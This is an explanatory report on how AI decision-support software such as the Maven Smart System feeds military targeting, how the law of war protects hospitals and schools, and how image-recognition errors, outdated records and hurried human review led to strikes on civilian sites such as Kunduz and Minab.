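# Military AI decision support and the mistaken targeting of hospitals and other civilian sites

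## How software helps turn a site into a target

Military targeting is the process of finding possible targets, choosing which to attack, matching a weapon to each, striking and assessing the damage. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Armed forces have used computers in this work for decades, and over the past ten years the United States, Israel and other countries have added software that learns from data. It searches satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and stored intelligence for possible targets, and sometimes ranks what it finds. People still formally decide whether to attack, but they usually judge a site from a record of it. If that record lists a school as a barracks, the error may carry through every later step.

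### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives recommendations to people, who decide whether to strike. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that such software can describe (flag a vehicle in an image), predict (forecast where troops will move) or recommend (nominate a target). An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It need not use AI, and some definitions include landmines.

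An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so safety depends on whether that person can challenge it. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the phase where forces carry out an attack, while decision support can shape the work from the first list of possible targets to the damage report.

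The distinction between systems that advise a person and weapons that fire by themselves is not always clear in practice. The American Patriot air-defence missile system can do either, since it has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Even when a person must approve each decision, approval can become a formality. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviewed a book by the journalist Katrina Manson on Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme. One officer in the book recalls agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded the programme's early support for Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

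Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, also object to the word "support" because it implies that the software helps the person who uses it. These objections are fair, but they concern how a force uses its software more than what the software is. The term remains useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that a person has really checked the software's output.

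### The path of one building

In a hypothetical case, an analyst suspects that a walled compound on the edge of a town stores missile parts. The compound has two long buildings and a yard where trucks park. In the US military, the steps that could make it a target follow doctrine set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Other countries divide the process differently, and in any country some steps overlap.

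A commander sets objectives, such as destroying the enemy's missile force, and analysts work out what kinds of site that force depends on. When a compound might be one of those sites, satellites photograph it, drones film it and receivers pick up nearby radio traffic. Software can count the trucks, connect the images with the signals and alert someone when the pattern changes. A person has to judge what the pattern means, because trucks and long buildings are as normal at a food warehouse as at a missile store.

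Once the analyst nominates the compound, the staff open an electronic folder for it. This folder is its target record, the entry in a military database that lists what a site is, where it is and why forces may attack it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the evidence that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Software can gather the images and reports for the folder and draft a summary. People record the building's function, and a certified analyst measures the exact point in three dimensions where the weapon should land. Regional commands maintain these databases in peacetime to support their war plans. Under the doctrine, they should keep the records current, but a record may still be years old when a planner needs it.

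The next step is target vetting, a check of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, which the doctrine makes optional. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet sites that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both military and civilian uses, but the agencies' answer is not binding. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because this would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the risky cases. That reasoning is sensible, but it means somebody must already doubt a record before the main check for wrong records begins. If the compound looks like an ordinary depot on file, it may never be vetted. Software that compares new images with old ones could help by giving someone a reason to doubt the record.

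Target validation checks whether attacking the site is lawful, within the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use weapons) and still useful. A board or similar body reviews the candidates. The force also keeps a no-strike list of sites that it may not attack without special authority. The doctrine gives hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies as examples. Software can compare coordinates with that list almost instantly. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on the law of war and on how to interpret the rules of engagement. But the lawyer and the board work largely from the record. If the site is recorded as "missile storage", they consider whether it is lawful to bomb missile storage. A compound that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

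Planners then pick a weapon. Computer models, which long predate the current wave of AI, predict what a given bomb will do to a building of a given size and hardness. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, or harm to civilians near a correctly identified target. Under the doctrine, the decision does not rest on any number alone, and strikes expected to cause harm above a set level go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American AI start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions, and commentators who think AI could improve collateral damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure.

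The commander sees the compound as one line on a ranked list of targets. Software can rank the targets and suggest which aircraft or ship should strike each one. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, and is responsible for the result. The unit that receives the order plans its own mission. Under the doctrine, the unit should confirm that the target still matters and that its location is correct before a crew drops the bomb or launches the missile.

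After a strike, analysts assess whether the weapon hit the target, what else it destroyed, whether the target still works and whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after and draft the report. This last step can also reveal that the building was never a missile store, but only if someone checks for that. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, considers failing to check the biggest risk. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that without such assessment a military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

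### Planned targets and targets found on the day

The compound went through deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to put a target into a plan. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes the two by timing and calls it a mistake to assume that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles. Planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets, and a building noticed in the afternoon may go through dynamic targeting that evening.

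The fast process has its own sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means establishing exactly where the object is and confirming its identity. Validation still happens during the "target" stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of rigour but accept that staff may know less about the target before the strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, several stages can run almost together, with a much shorter approval process.

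Staff have typically had time to check a planned target, but the information may have become outdated since then. A dynamic target is typically based on something a sensor detected minutes ago, and staff may not have time to find out what it is. Faster software helps mostly with this lack of time. It doesn't help with outdated records unless someone sets it to look for them.

### The kinds of software involved

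News reports tend to call all of this "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term is too broad, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. Older decision-support programs follow written rules and always return the same answer for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer programs find statistical patterns in large datasets, and even specialists may struggle to trace how a program reached a given output.

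Image recognition is the most familiar of the newer kinds of software. A developer trains a model on many labelled pictures until it can mark tanks, aircraft or buildings in new ones. The model works from appearance, and a building's appearance is only limited evidence of what goes on inside.

Data fusion combines information from different sources about the same place or object. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial example, MetaConstellation, made by the American data-analysis company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social media, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. Fusion can place an accurate new photograph and an outdated description at the same point on a map.

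Scoring software rates people or places by how closely their data resemble those of known targets. For a person, the data might be movements and daily habits, which analysts call a pattern of life. Israel's best-known systems of this general type are Gospel, which reportedly recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Nadibaidze and colleagues discuss the reported use of both in Gaza after the attacks of 7 October 2023.

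Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, interpret and produce text. In a headquarters they can summarise reports, draft briefings and answer questions in plain English about what other programs have found. One platform may combine several kinds of software, so "AI picked the target" can mean that a program spotted a launcher in a photograph, or that it sorted a list people compiled years earlier.

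### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform on which US forces combine intelligence, view possible targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a much narrower project that Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved in April 2017. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had conceived it as a way to have software watch drone video. The military was filming more than its analysts could view. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), an interview about Manson's book, Manson gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

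The team sent its first algorithms to Somalia before the end of that year, and they performed poorly. They examined each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. After some adjustment, it spotted a person hiding in bushes during a live raid whom human screeners had missed. Kraus reports that its detections were still wrong more than half the time. That figure describes a first version in the field and does not indicate how accurate the software is in 2026, but it shows that a detector can be useful to soldiers even when most of its detections are false.

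Google worked on the early project and declined to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor then took Palantir his idea for a digital map of the battlefield, which he had first wanted Google to build. It would let an officer click a white dot, get its coordinates and aim at it. The map became the Maven Smart System, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the system to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, a term chosen to avoid the word "target". It passed 267 of them on the busiest day. The system has since spread to every US combatant command, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven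 Smart System*).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the current display at a Palantir event in March 2026, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises his account. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, and now look at one screen that merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. Manson puts the number of data feeds at about 179. The software identifies the unit best placed to hit a given target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer can identify a target and order action against it by clicking within the same program. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Most of the steps in the example of the imaginary compound can therefore take place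 within a single product, and people at different steps may be looking at the same entry when they believe they are checking one another.

Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, became part of the platform in late 2024. Its exact role in the Iran war is unclear. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Manson describes a smaller role for the language model, which speeds up the processes that lead to a decision while computer vision finds objects. Both accounts can be true, since the Post's sources were describing the combined system. They leave open whether Claude itself ever proposed a site or only helped officers sort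 and describe sites that came from elsewhere. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The company had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. By May, Klare writes, the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Claude's role. In June a senior Pentagon official said the military had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the attacks on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

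### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March the Pentagon said that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reported. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, later counted about 6,000 targets in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). At the September conference, Stanley repeated the figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days and credited Maven with helping to achieve it.

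That is roughly 340 targets a day, in line with the 300 to 500 a day that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated after three weeks. The totals all come from the side that carried out the strikes. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, while news organisations documented damage to civilian facilities.

Software was probably not the only reason for this pace. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening day as the culmination of months and in some cases years of planning against that set of targets, and Manson told Hendrix that hitting a thousand targets in a day could be done without AI. The first wave, in which a missile hit the school at Minab, probably drew heavily on existing records. Later strikes relied somewhat less on advance planning. Caine said on 8 April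 that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had been dynamic, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. Quick detection and paperwork matter most for such targets, and Central Command told Manson that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the material on a target, and that mistakes will follow. The daily average works out to about one target every four minutes around the clock. That figure alone is not enough to confirm his claim, because many teams worked in parallel and some had prepared their targets long before. None of the published totals show how long anyone spent on a single record.

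## What counts as a mistaken target, and how the law protects hospitals

A strike can kill patients in a hospital even when the target record is accurate. The crew may have aimed at the barracks next door, or the commander may have known that the building was a hospital but believed that fighters had taken it over. These events have different causes and the law treats them differently, although governments tend to call them all mistakes or tragedies.

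### Four ways to hit a hospital

Misidentification means mistaking a civilian person or site for a military target. The weapon often hits exactly where its users aimed it. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said an outdated map had led it to believe the building was a Yugoslav government supply office. China and Serbia rejected that explanation.

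*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a smaller case in Syria. A US task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. The task force hit a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions. It treated these as confirmation and got approval to strike three buildings. A later military review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions, and concluded that the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

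In collateral damage, by contrast, the attacker identifies the target correctly. During the same 1999 campaign, a NATO aircraft bombed the Grdelica railway bridge, a lawful target, just as a train was about to cross. The pilot then fired a second bomb, which also hit the train, and ten people died. A weapon can also miss and hit a place that nobody chose, because its guidance fails or an enemy jams it.

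The remaining possibility is a deliberate attack on a site that the attacker believes has lost its legal protection. Hathaway and Khan found an example in Mosul, where the US-led coalition took a hospital off a list of restricted targets after concluding that civilians had left and only Islamic State was using the building. A week before the strike, surveillance showed children there, and the planners responded by choosing to attack at night. The military itself assessed that the strike killed at least four civilians and injured six. The error was about who was still using the building, which everyone involved knew was a hospital.

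Better identification prevents only the first of these errors. A program that labelled every building in Mosul correctly would have labelled that one "hospital", and the strike could have gone ahead anyway. Preventing the strike would have taken better evidence about what was happening inside. Limiting collateral damage depends on knowing who is nearby and on the choice of weapon and timing, while misses are mostly an engineering problem.

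Khan, an investigative reporter, sued to obtain more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases where the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians. At the sites Khan visited for the New York Times, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failure to notice civilians was a factor in 37 percent of incidents at those sites, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties. These casualty shares total more than 100 percent, so some strikes must have involved both errors. The visited sites were a small sample from one air campaign, but they suggest that the military undercounts misidentification and that identifying every target correctly would not have prevented most of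 the incidents.

### What the treaties require

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, defines these in Article 52(2). The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, calls that last phrase critical because it requires a judgement about the object as it is at the time of the attack. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard this definition as customary law, which binds all states.

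Hospitals have additional protection. Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids attacks on civilian hospitals in any circumstances and obliges the warring parties to respect and protect them at all times. The First Convention gives similar protection to an army's medical units, including field hospitals treating soldiers. A red cross or red crescent makes a hospital easier to recognise, but the protection does not depend on the emblem.

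Under Article 19 of the Fourth Convention, a civilian hospital can lose its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian duties. Firing from the roof or running a command post in the basement would count. A hospital does not lose protection by treating wounded enemy fighters, or by holding rifles that staff have taken from those patients and not yet handed over.

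Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. The staff can use that time to end the misuse, move the patients, or tell the attacker that it is wrong about what is happening inside. An attacker that has mistaken a hospital for a barracks won't send this warning, so the requirement doesn't prevent attacks caused by misidentification. If the hospital loses its protection, the attacker must still follow the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm, including harm to patients, that is excessive compared with the military gain.

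The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* accepts the duty to warn but allows forces under heavy fire from a hospital to shoot back in self-defence without a warning. This exception matters on the ground, where soldiers can see where the fire is coming from, but has little bearing on a missile that planners aimed at a fixed building days earlier.

Under Article 52(3) of Protocol I, if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The United States long denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The US manual changed in 2023 and now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School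 a War Crime?*). This is close to the treaty rule, but the test is what the information indicates, not whether any doubt remains. Under either version, the presumption doesn't help if an old record lists a clinic as a barracks and nobody questions it, because nobody is in doubt.

The duty to verify is meant to fill that gap. Article 57 of Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is not under special protection. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a pilot under fire is expected to do less to verify a target than a planning staff with a month to prepare. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command, since senior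 commanders can order new satellite images that junior ones often cannot. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty covers the whole targeting process, including the stages where decision-support software helps to classify objects.

The United States accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law but describes it more loosely. According to Kumar, Australia, France and the Netherlands are among the states that read the rules as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites before an attack. The US manual sets a standard of due diligence, which depends on whether those using force distinguished lawful from unlawful targets in good faith, based on the information available to them at the time. Under this standard, poor military judgement alone does not breach the duty. The difference matters when the available information is old and a newer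 image would have been easy to get. A good-faith test could excuse the person who relied on the old file, but it is much harder to excuse the staff who never ordered a new image if the duty is to do everything feasible.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 28 September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan, and Afghan troops with American air support began fighting to retake it. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital there. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to all the warring parties and confirmed them with US officials on 29 September. The hospital was on the American no-strike list.

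In the early hours of 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship was supporting Afghan forces, who wanted it to fire on the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, which the Taliban had taken. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, presented the findings of the military investigation that November. The crew had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. In flight, an equipment failure cut off email and images. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved to a more distant orbit, where their targeting system became less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the headquarters, the system pointed to an open field. They looked nearby for a large building that matched the Afghans' radio description and found the hospital.

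The crew and their headquarters had several chances to catch the error. When the gunship came closer again, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description and kept the hospital as their target, though they saw no hostile activity there. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. NBC later reported that cockpit recordings showed the crew asking whether the strike was legal.

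The firing began at 02:08. About ten minutes later, MSF staff telephoned American officers to say their hospital was under attack. According to the investigation, the gunship fired 211 shells in 29 minutes, and commanders did not grasp what was happening until 02:37. MSF said the attack ended later, at around 03:00 to 03:15, at least half an hour after the first calls. The attack killed 42 people: 14 staff, 24 patients and four relatives of patients. The investigators pointed out that the building had no recognised emblem visible at night. MSF answered that it was one of the few buildings in the city with its lights on.

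The Kunduz strike did not involve AI, and American forces already had the hospital's correct coordinates. A simple program that compared the gunship's aim point with the no-strike list would have raised an alarm at Bagram, but someone there would still have had to act on it within a minute.

Accounts also differ on which kind of error this was. Afghan officials said that 10 to 15 fighters had been hiding in the hospital, and the Associated Press reported that American analysts had been studying it for days because they suspected a Pakistani operative of coordinating the Taliban from there. If that suspicion had prompted the strike, it would have been a deliberate attack on a hospital, and unlawful at least because the attackers gave no warning. MSF said there were no armed fighters in the compound. About 20 of the hospital's 105 patients were wounded Taliban, whom the law protects as patients.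 The US investigation concluded that neither the crew nor the special forces directing them knew that the building was a medical facility, which makes the strike a misidentification. That account is detailed and coherent, but it comes from the force that carried out the attack, and MSF called for an independent inquiry without getting one. The wreckage would have looked the same either way, so an investigator has to establish what the attackers believed to tell misidentification from deliberate attack.

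### Three cases that test the definitions

A clinic that opened five years ago in a former barracks might still have the long blocks and perimeter wall of a military site, and its target record might still list it as one. The building's past use has no legal weight, because Article 52(2) concerns present circumstances. A strike on the clinic would be misidentification even if the bomb landed exactly where it was aimed. A new image, a check against a list of health facilities or a telephone call could prevent the mistake. The clinic would remain a protected medical unit even if it treated only soldiers and stood inside a working base, although the buildings around it would then be lawful targets.

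A hospital with fighters inside is a harder case, because correctly identifying the building does very little to settle whether it may be attacked. Fighters being treated there are patients, and those guarding the door with light weapons may be there to protect the wounded, which the law permits. But fighters who direct artillery from the second floor are committing acts harmful to the enemy, and after an unheeded warning the hospital may become a lawful target, subject to proportionality. From above, all three groups may look like armed men going in and out. An attacker who confuses them has made a serious error about how the hospital is being used, which a system trained to recognise buildings will not correct. Software that tracks people or intercepts calls might help, but it might also supply weak evidence that a commander eager to strike finds convincing, much as secondary explosions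 convinced the task force near Raqqa.

When a school shares a block with a military base, the deaths of children in a strike could result from three different errors. If planners believed the school was one of the base's buildings and aimed at it, they misidentified it. If they aimed at a barracks and the blast brought down the school's wall, the harm was collateral, and the legal dispute is about proportionality and precautions. If they aimed at the barracks but the missile strayed and hit the school, it missed its target. The first step is therefore to find out where the planners put the aim point. At Minab, the reported findings suggest that planners misidentified the school, choosing the building itself as the target based on outdated data.

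Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* argues that the attackers were grossly negligent if they failed to recognise the school. If they knew a school was next to the base and still attacked during lessons, when they could have waited until night, it considers them reckless and says they may have committed a war crime.

### What follows from an honest mistake

An honest belief does not settle whether a strike was lawful. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Hathaway and Khan discuss, separates reasonable honest mistakes from unreasonable ones. If the attackers took every feasible precaution and still got it wrong, the law of war appears to excuse the deaths. If a feasible check would have revealed the error, the attackers broke the duty to verify, whatever they believed. Milanovic considers the Belgrade embassy strike an unreasonable mistake, and Hathaway and Khan use the same reasoning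 to conclude that the Kunduz strike was one too.

Lawyers disagree about which other rules such a strike violates. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that a good-faith error breaches the ban on attacking civilian objects, because the attackers thought they were aiming at a military one. He thinks the attackers at Minab almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions. *When Intelligence Fails* reads the ban as applying regardless of what the attackers believed, so hitting a school violates it on its face, but notes that the United States regards a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough to comply. The dispute matters to prosecutors because attacking civilians is an established war crime, while failing to verify a target is not.

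More than 100 international law experts, including Hathaway, wrote in an open letter in April 2026 that the Minab strike probably violated the law of war and might be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Several former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army replied in Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*. They accepted that relying on the old intelligence may have been unreasonable but objected to reaching a conclusion before knowing whether anyone involved had reason to distrust it. They argued that a commander who orders a long-range attack has to rely on information from others and cannot guarantee that every assessment in a large campaign is correct. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law of war is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die.

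The advisers are right that a bad outcome proves nothing about any one person's judgement, but their argument is weaker as a defence of the armed force as a whole. The commander may have had no reason to doubt the file. However, those who plan attacks also have a duty to verify targets, and the organisation that kept the file may have had years to check it.

Whether anyone committed a crime depends on their state of mind. A person is reckless if they noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway, and negligent if they should have noticed it but didn't. The International Committee of the Red Cross has held for decades that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same position in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal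 Court, generally requires more for a conviction, namely intent and knowledge, so an honest belief that a hospital was a barracks rules out conviction even if the belief was unreasonable. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court.

Hathaway and Khan argue that the Rome Statute sets a high bar because the court is a last resort for the gravest crimes, and that customary law elsewhere still covers recklessness. In their view, some strikes that governments call mistakes are war crimes. Other scholars disagree. Kevin Jon Heller argued that the men who shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, apparently mistaking it for a military transport, had committed murder but not a war crime.

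Jens Ohlin worried that if intent includes recklessness, every commander who accepts some collateral damage becomes a criminal, since such a commander knows that civilians will die. He proposed a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a different issue, and their argument seems stronger. Collateral harm can be lawful if it is proportionate to the gain from hitting a real military target, but attacking a hospital mistaken for a barracks brings no such gain.

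Under the recklessness standard, staff who never look at a site may be harder to convict than staff who looked and had doubts, because those who never look learn of no specific risk. Alex Whiting, writing about Kunduz, suggested one way round this. He thought the clearest case for prosecution would be a commander who had time to reflect and did not care whether targets were civilian. United Nations investigators reasoned similarly about Minab in September 2026, finding that the United States had struck while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the investigators could have said more to make that case convincing. The Pentagon had not released its own report by then, according to the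 Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and without it outsiders can say little about what any individual knew.

The United States sets an even higher threshold for criminal charges in practice. After Kunduz the military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged nobody. It acknowledged that some had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, but said the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar explains that US military law generally reads "willfully" as deliberate, and that the military's criminal code does not list war crimes as such. Rona believes the federal War Crimes Act could apply, because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take all necessary steps to spare hospitals and similar buildings as far as possible. The former Army advisers doubt that the act covers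 a reckless decision to attack. Dereliction of duty, an offence under the military code, looks like a more realistic charge, as *When Intelligence Fails* suggests. A prosecutor would need to show that a service member had a duty to keep the data current, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. The hardest part would be linking the failure to a particular person.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions requires governments to respect the rules and ensure respect for them. A state that violates the law of war owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also stresses the duty to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute. The United States has usually made voluntary payments without admitting legal fault. After Kunduz it offered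 $6,000 to each family that had lost someone.

Hathaway, who wrote the article's proposals for reform without Khan, sees more promise in this kind of responsibility than in wider criminal liability, because punishing individuals does not repair a faulty system. Before strikes on the Syrian town of Tabqa in 2017, the coalition approved one supposed Islamic State headquarters as a target on the basis of a single report almost six months old. The files on a supposed weapons factory were 10 and 28 months old and showed that the building had once been a bakery. A later review found that the strikes there had killed ten civilians. Jailing one analyst would not have updated the other files, so Hathaway wants the law to emphasise a state's obligation to correct systems that keep producing the same errors. The article does not examine AI, but a footnote raises the question of whether a state would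 have a similar duty to find and fix errors in its military software.

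## How image recognition mislabels buildings and vehicles

The planners at Tabqa relied on old files, but new images can also mislead. If image-recognition software labels a hospital as a military building, the label enters the target record as new intelligence, and an analyst may take it as confirmation of an old suspicion. Even when the software labels an object correctly, people can draw the wrong conclusion about what it is for.

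### Labels and confidence scores

To build a detector, a developer collects thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labeled them "tank," "truck," "aircraft" or "barracks." A training program compares the model's labels for each image with the human ones and adjusts the model's settings slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model responds to whatever shapes, textures and shadows went with each label, even though nobody chose those patterns. If most of the barracks in the training images stood beside a parade ground, the model may treat an open rectangle of bare earth as evidence of a barracks, and so mislabel a school whose playground looks similar.

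The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, compares image recognition with how small children learn to tell cars apart. It expects the software to help with masses of images "if definable signatures exist", and notes that algorithms can work at a larger scale than people but not necessarily more accurately.

The model also attaches a score to each label. A typical classifier computes a raw number for every possible label and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100 percent. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a model has only three labels and gives a roof 3.0 for barracks, 1.0 for warehouse and 0.5 for school. The powers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, so the shares are 82, 11 and 7 percent, and the operator's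 screen shows "barracks, 82%".

That figure only compares the available labels with one another. If the building is a hospital, this model has no label for it, but the shares still add up to 100 percent and "barracks" still ranks first. Developers can add a category for everything else, but the model has to learn that category from examples too.

To check whether the scores work as probabilities, a tester can gather all the detections that scored around 80 percent and count how many were right. If about 80 percent were, specialists call the model calibrated. If not, developers can rescale the scores. The result holds only for images like the ones in the test, so in a different town or with a different camera, detections that score 80 percent may be right more or less often.

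### New places, weather and sensors

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an extreme case of this, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental Air Force program had performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

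In Simpson's account, the 90 percent was the program's own score, not the result of a test. People often retell this as a story about a model that the Air Force had believed to be 90 percent accurate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described it that way in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). The difference matters to an operator, who can ask to see a test result but sees the score beside the object on the screen, where it looks like information about that object. In this case, the score gave no sign that the program was working outside the conditions it had learned from.

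Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that image recognition programs become what engineers call brittle when their training data contain too much from one viewpoint and too little from other angles, distances and conditions. Makers of driverless cars can film more streets, but armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little else, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Some developers fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. These can supply missing angles of a known missile, but artificial images of hospitals will be only as varied as their designer's idea of what hospitals look like.

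Project Maven ran into the same problem repeatedly. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Manson told Bateman, the algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon for help and retrained the models overnight on the long Russian column outside Kyiv. The software then began to detect objects. At sea, Manson told Hendrix, spray on a camera lens sometimes made an algorithm lose track of the ship it was following.

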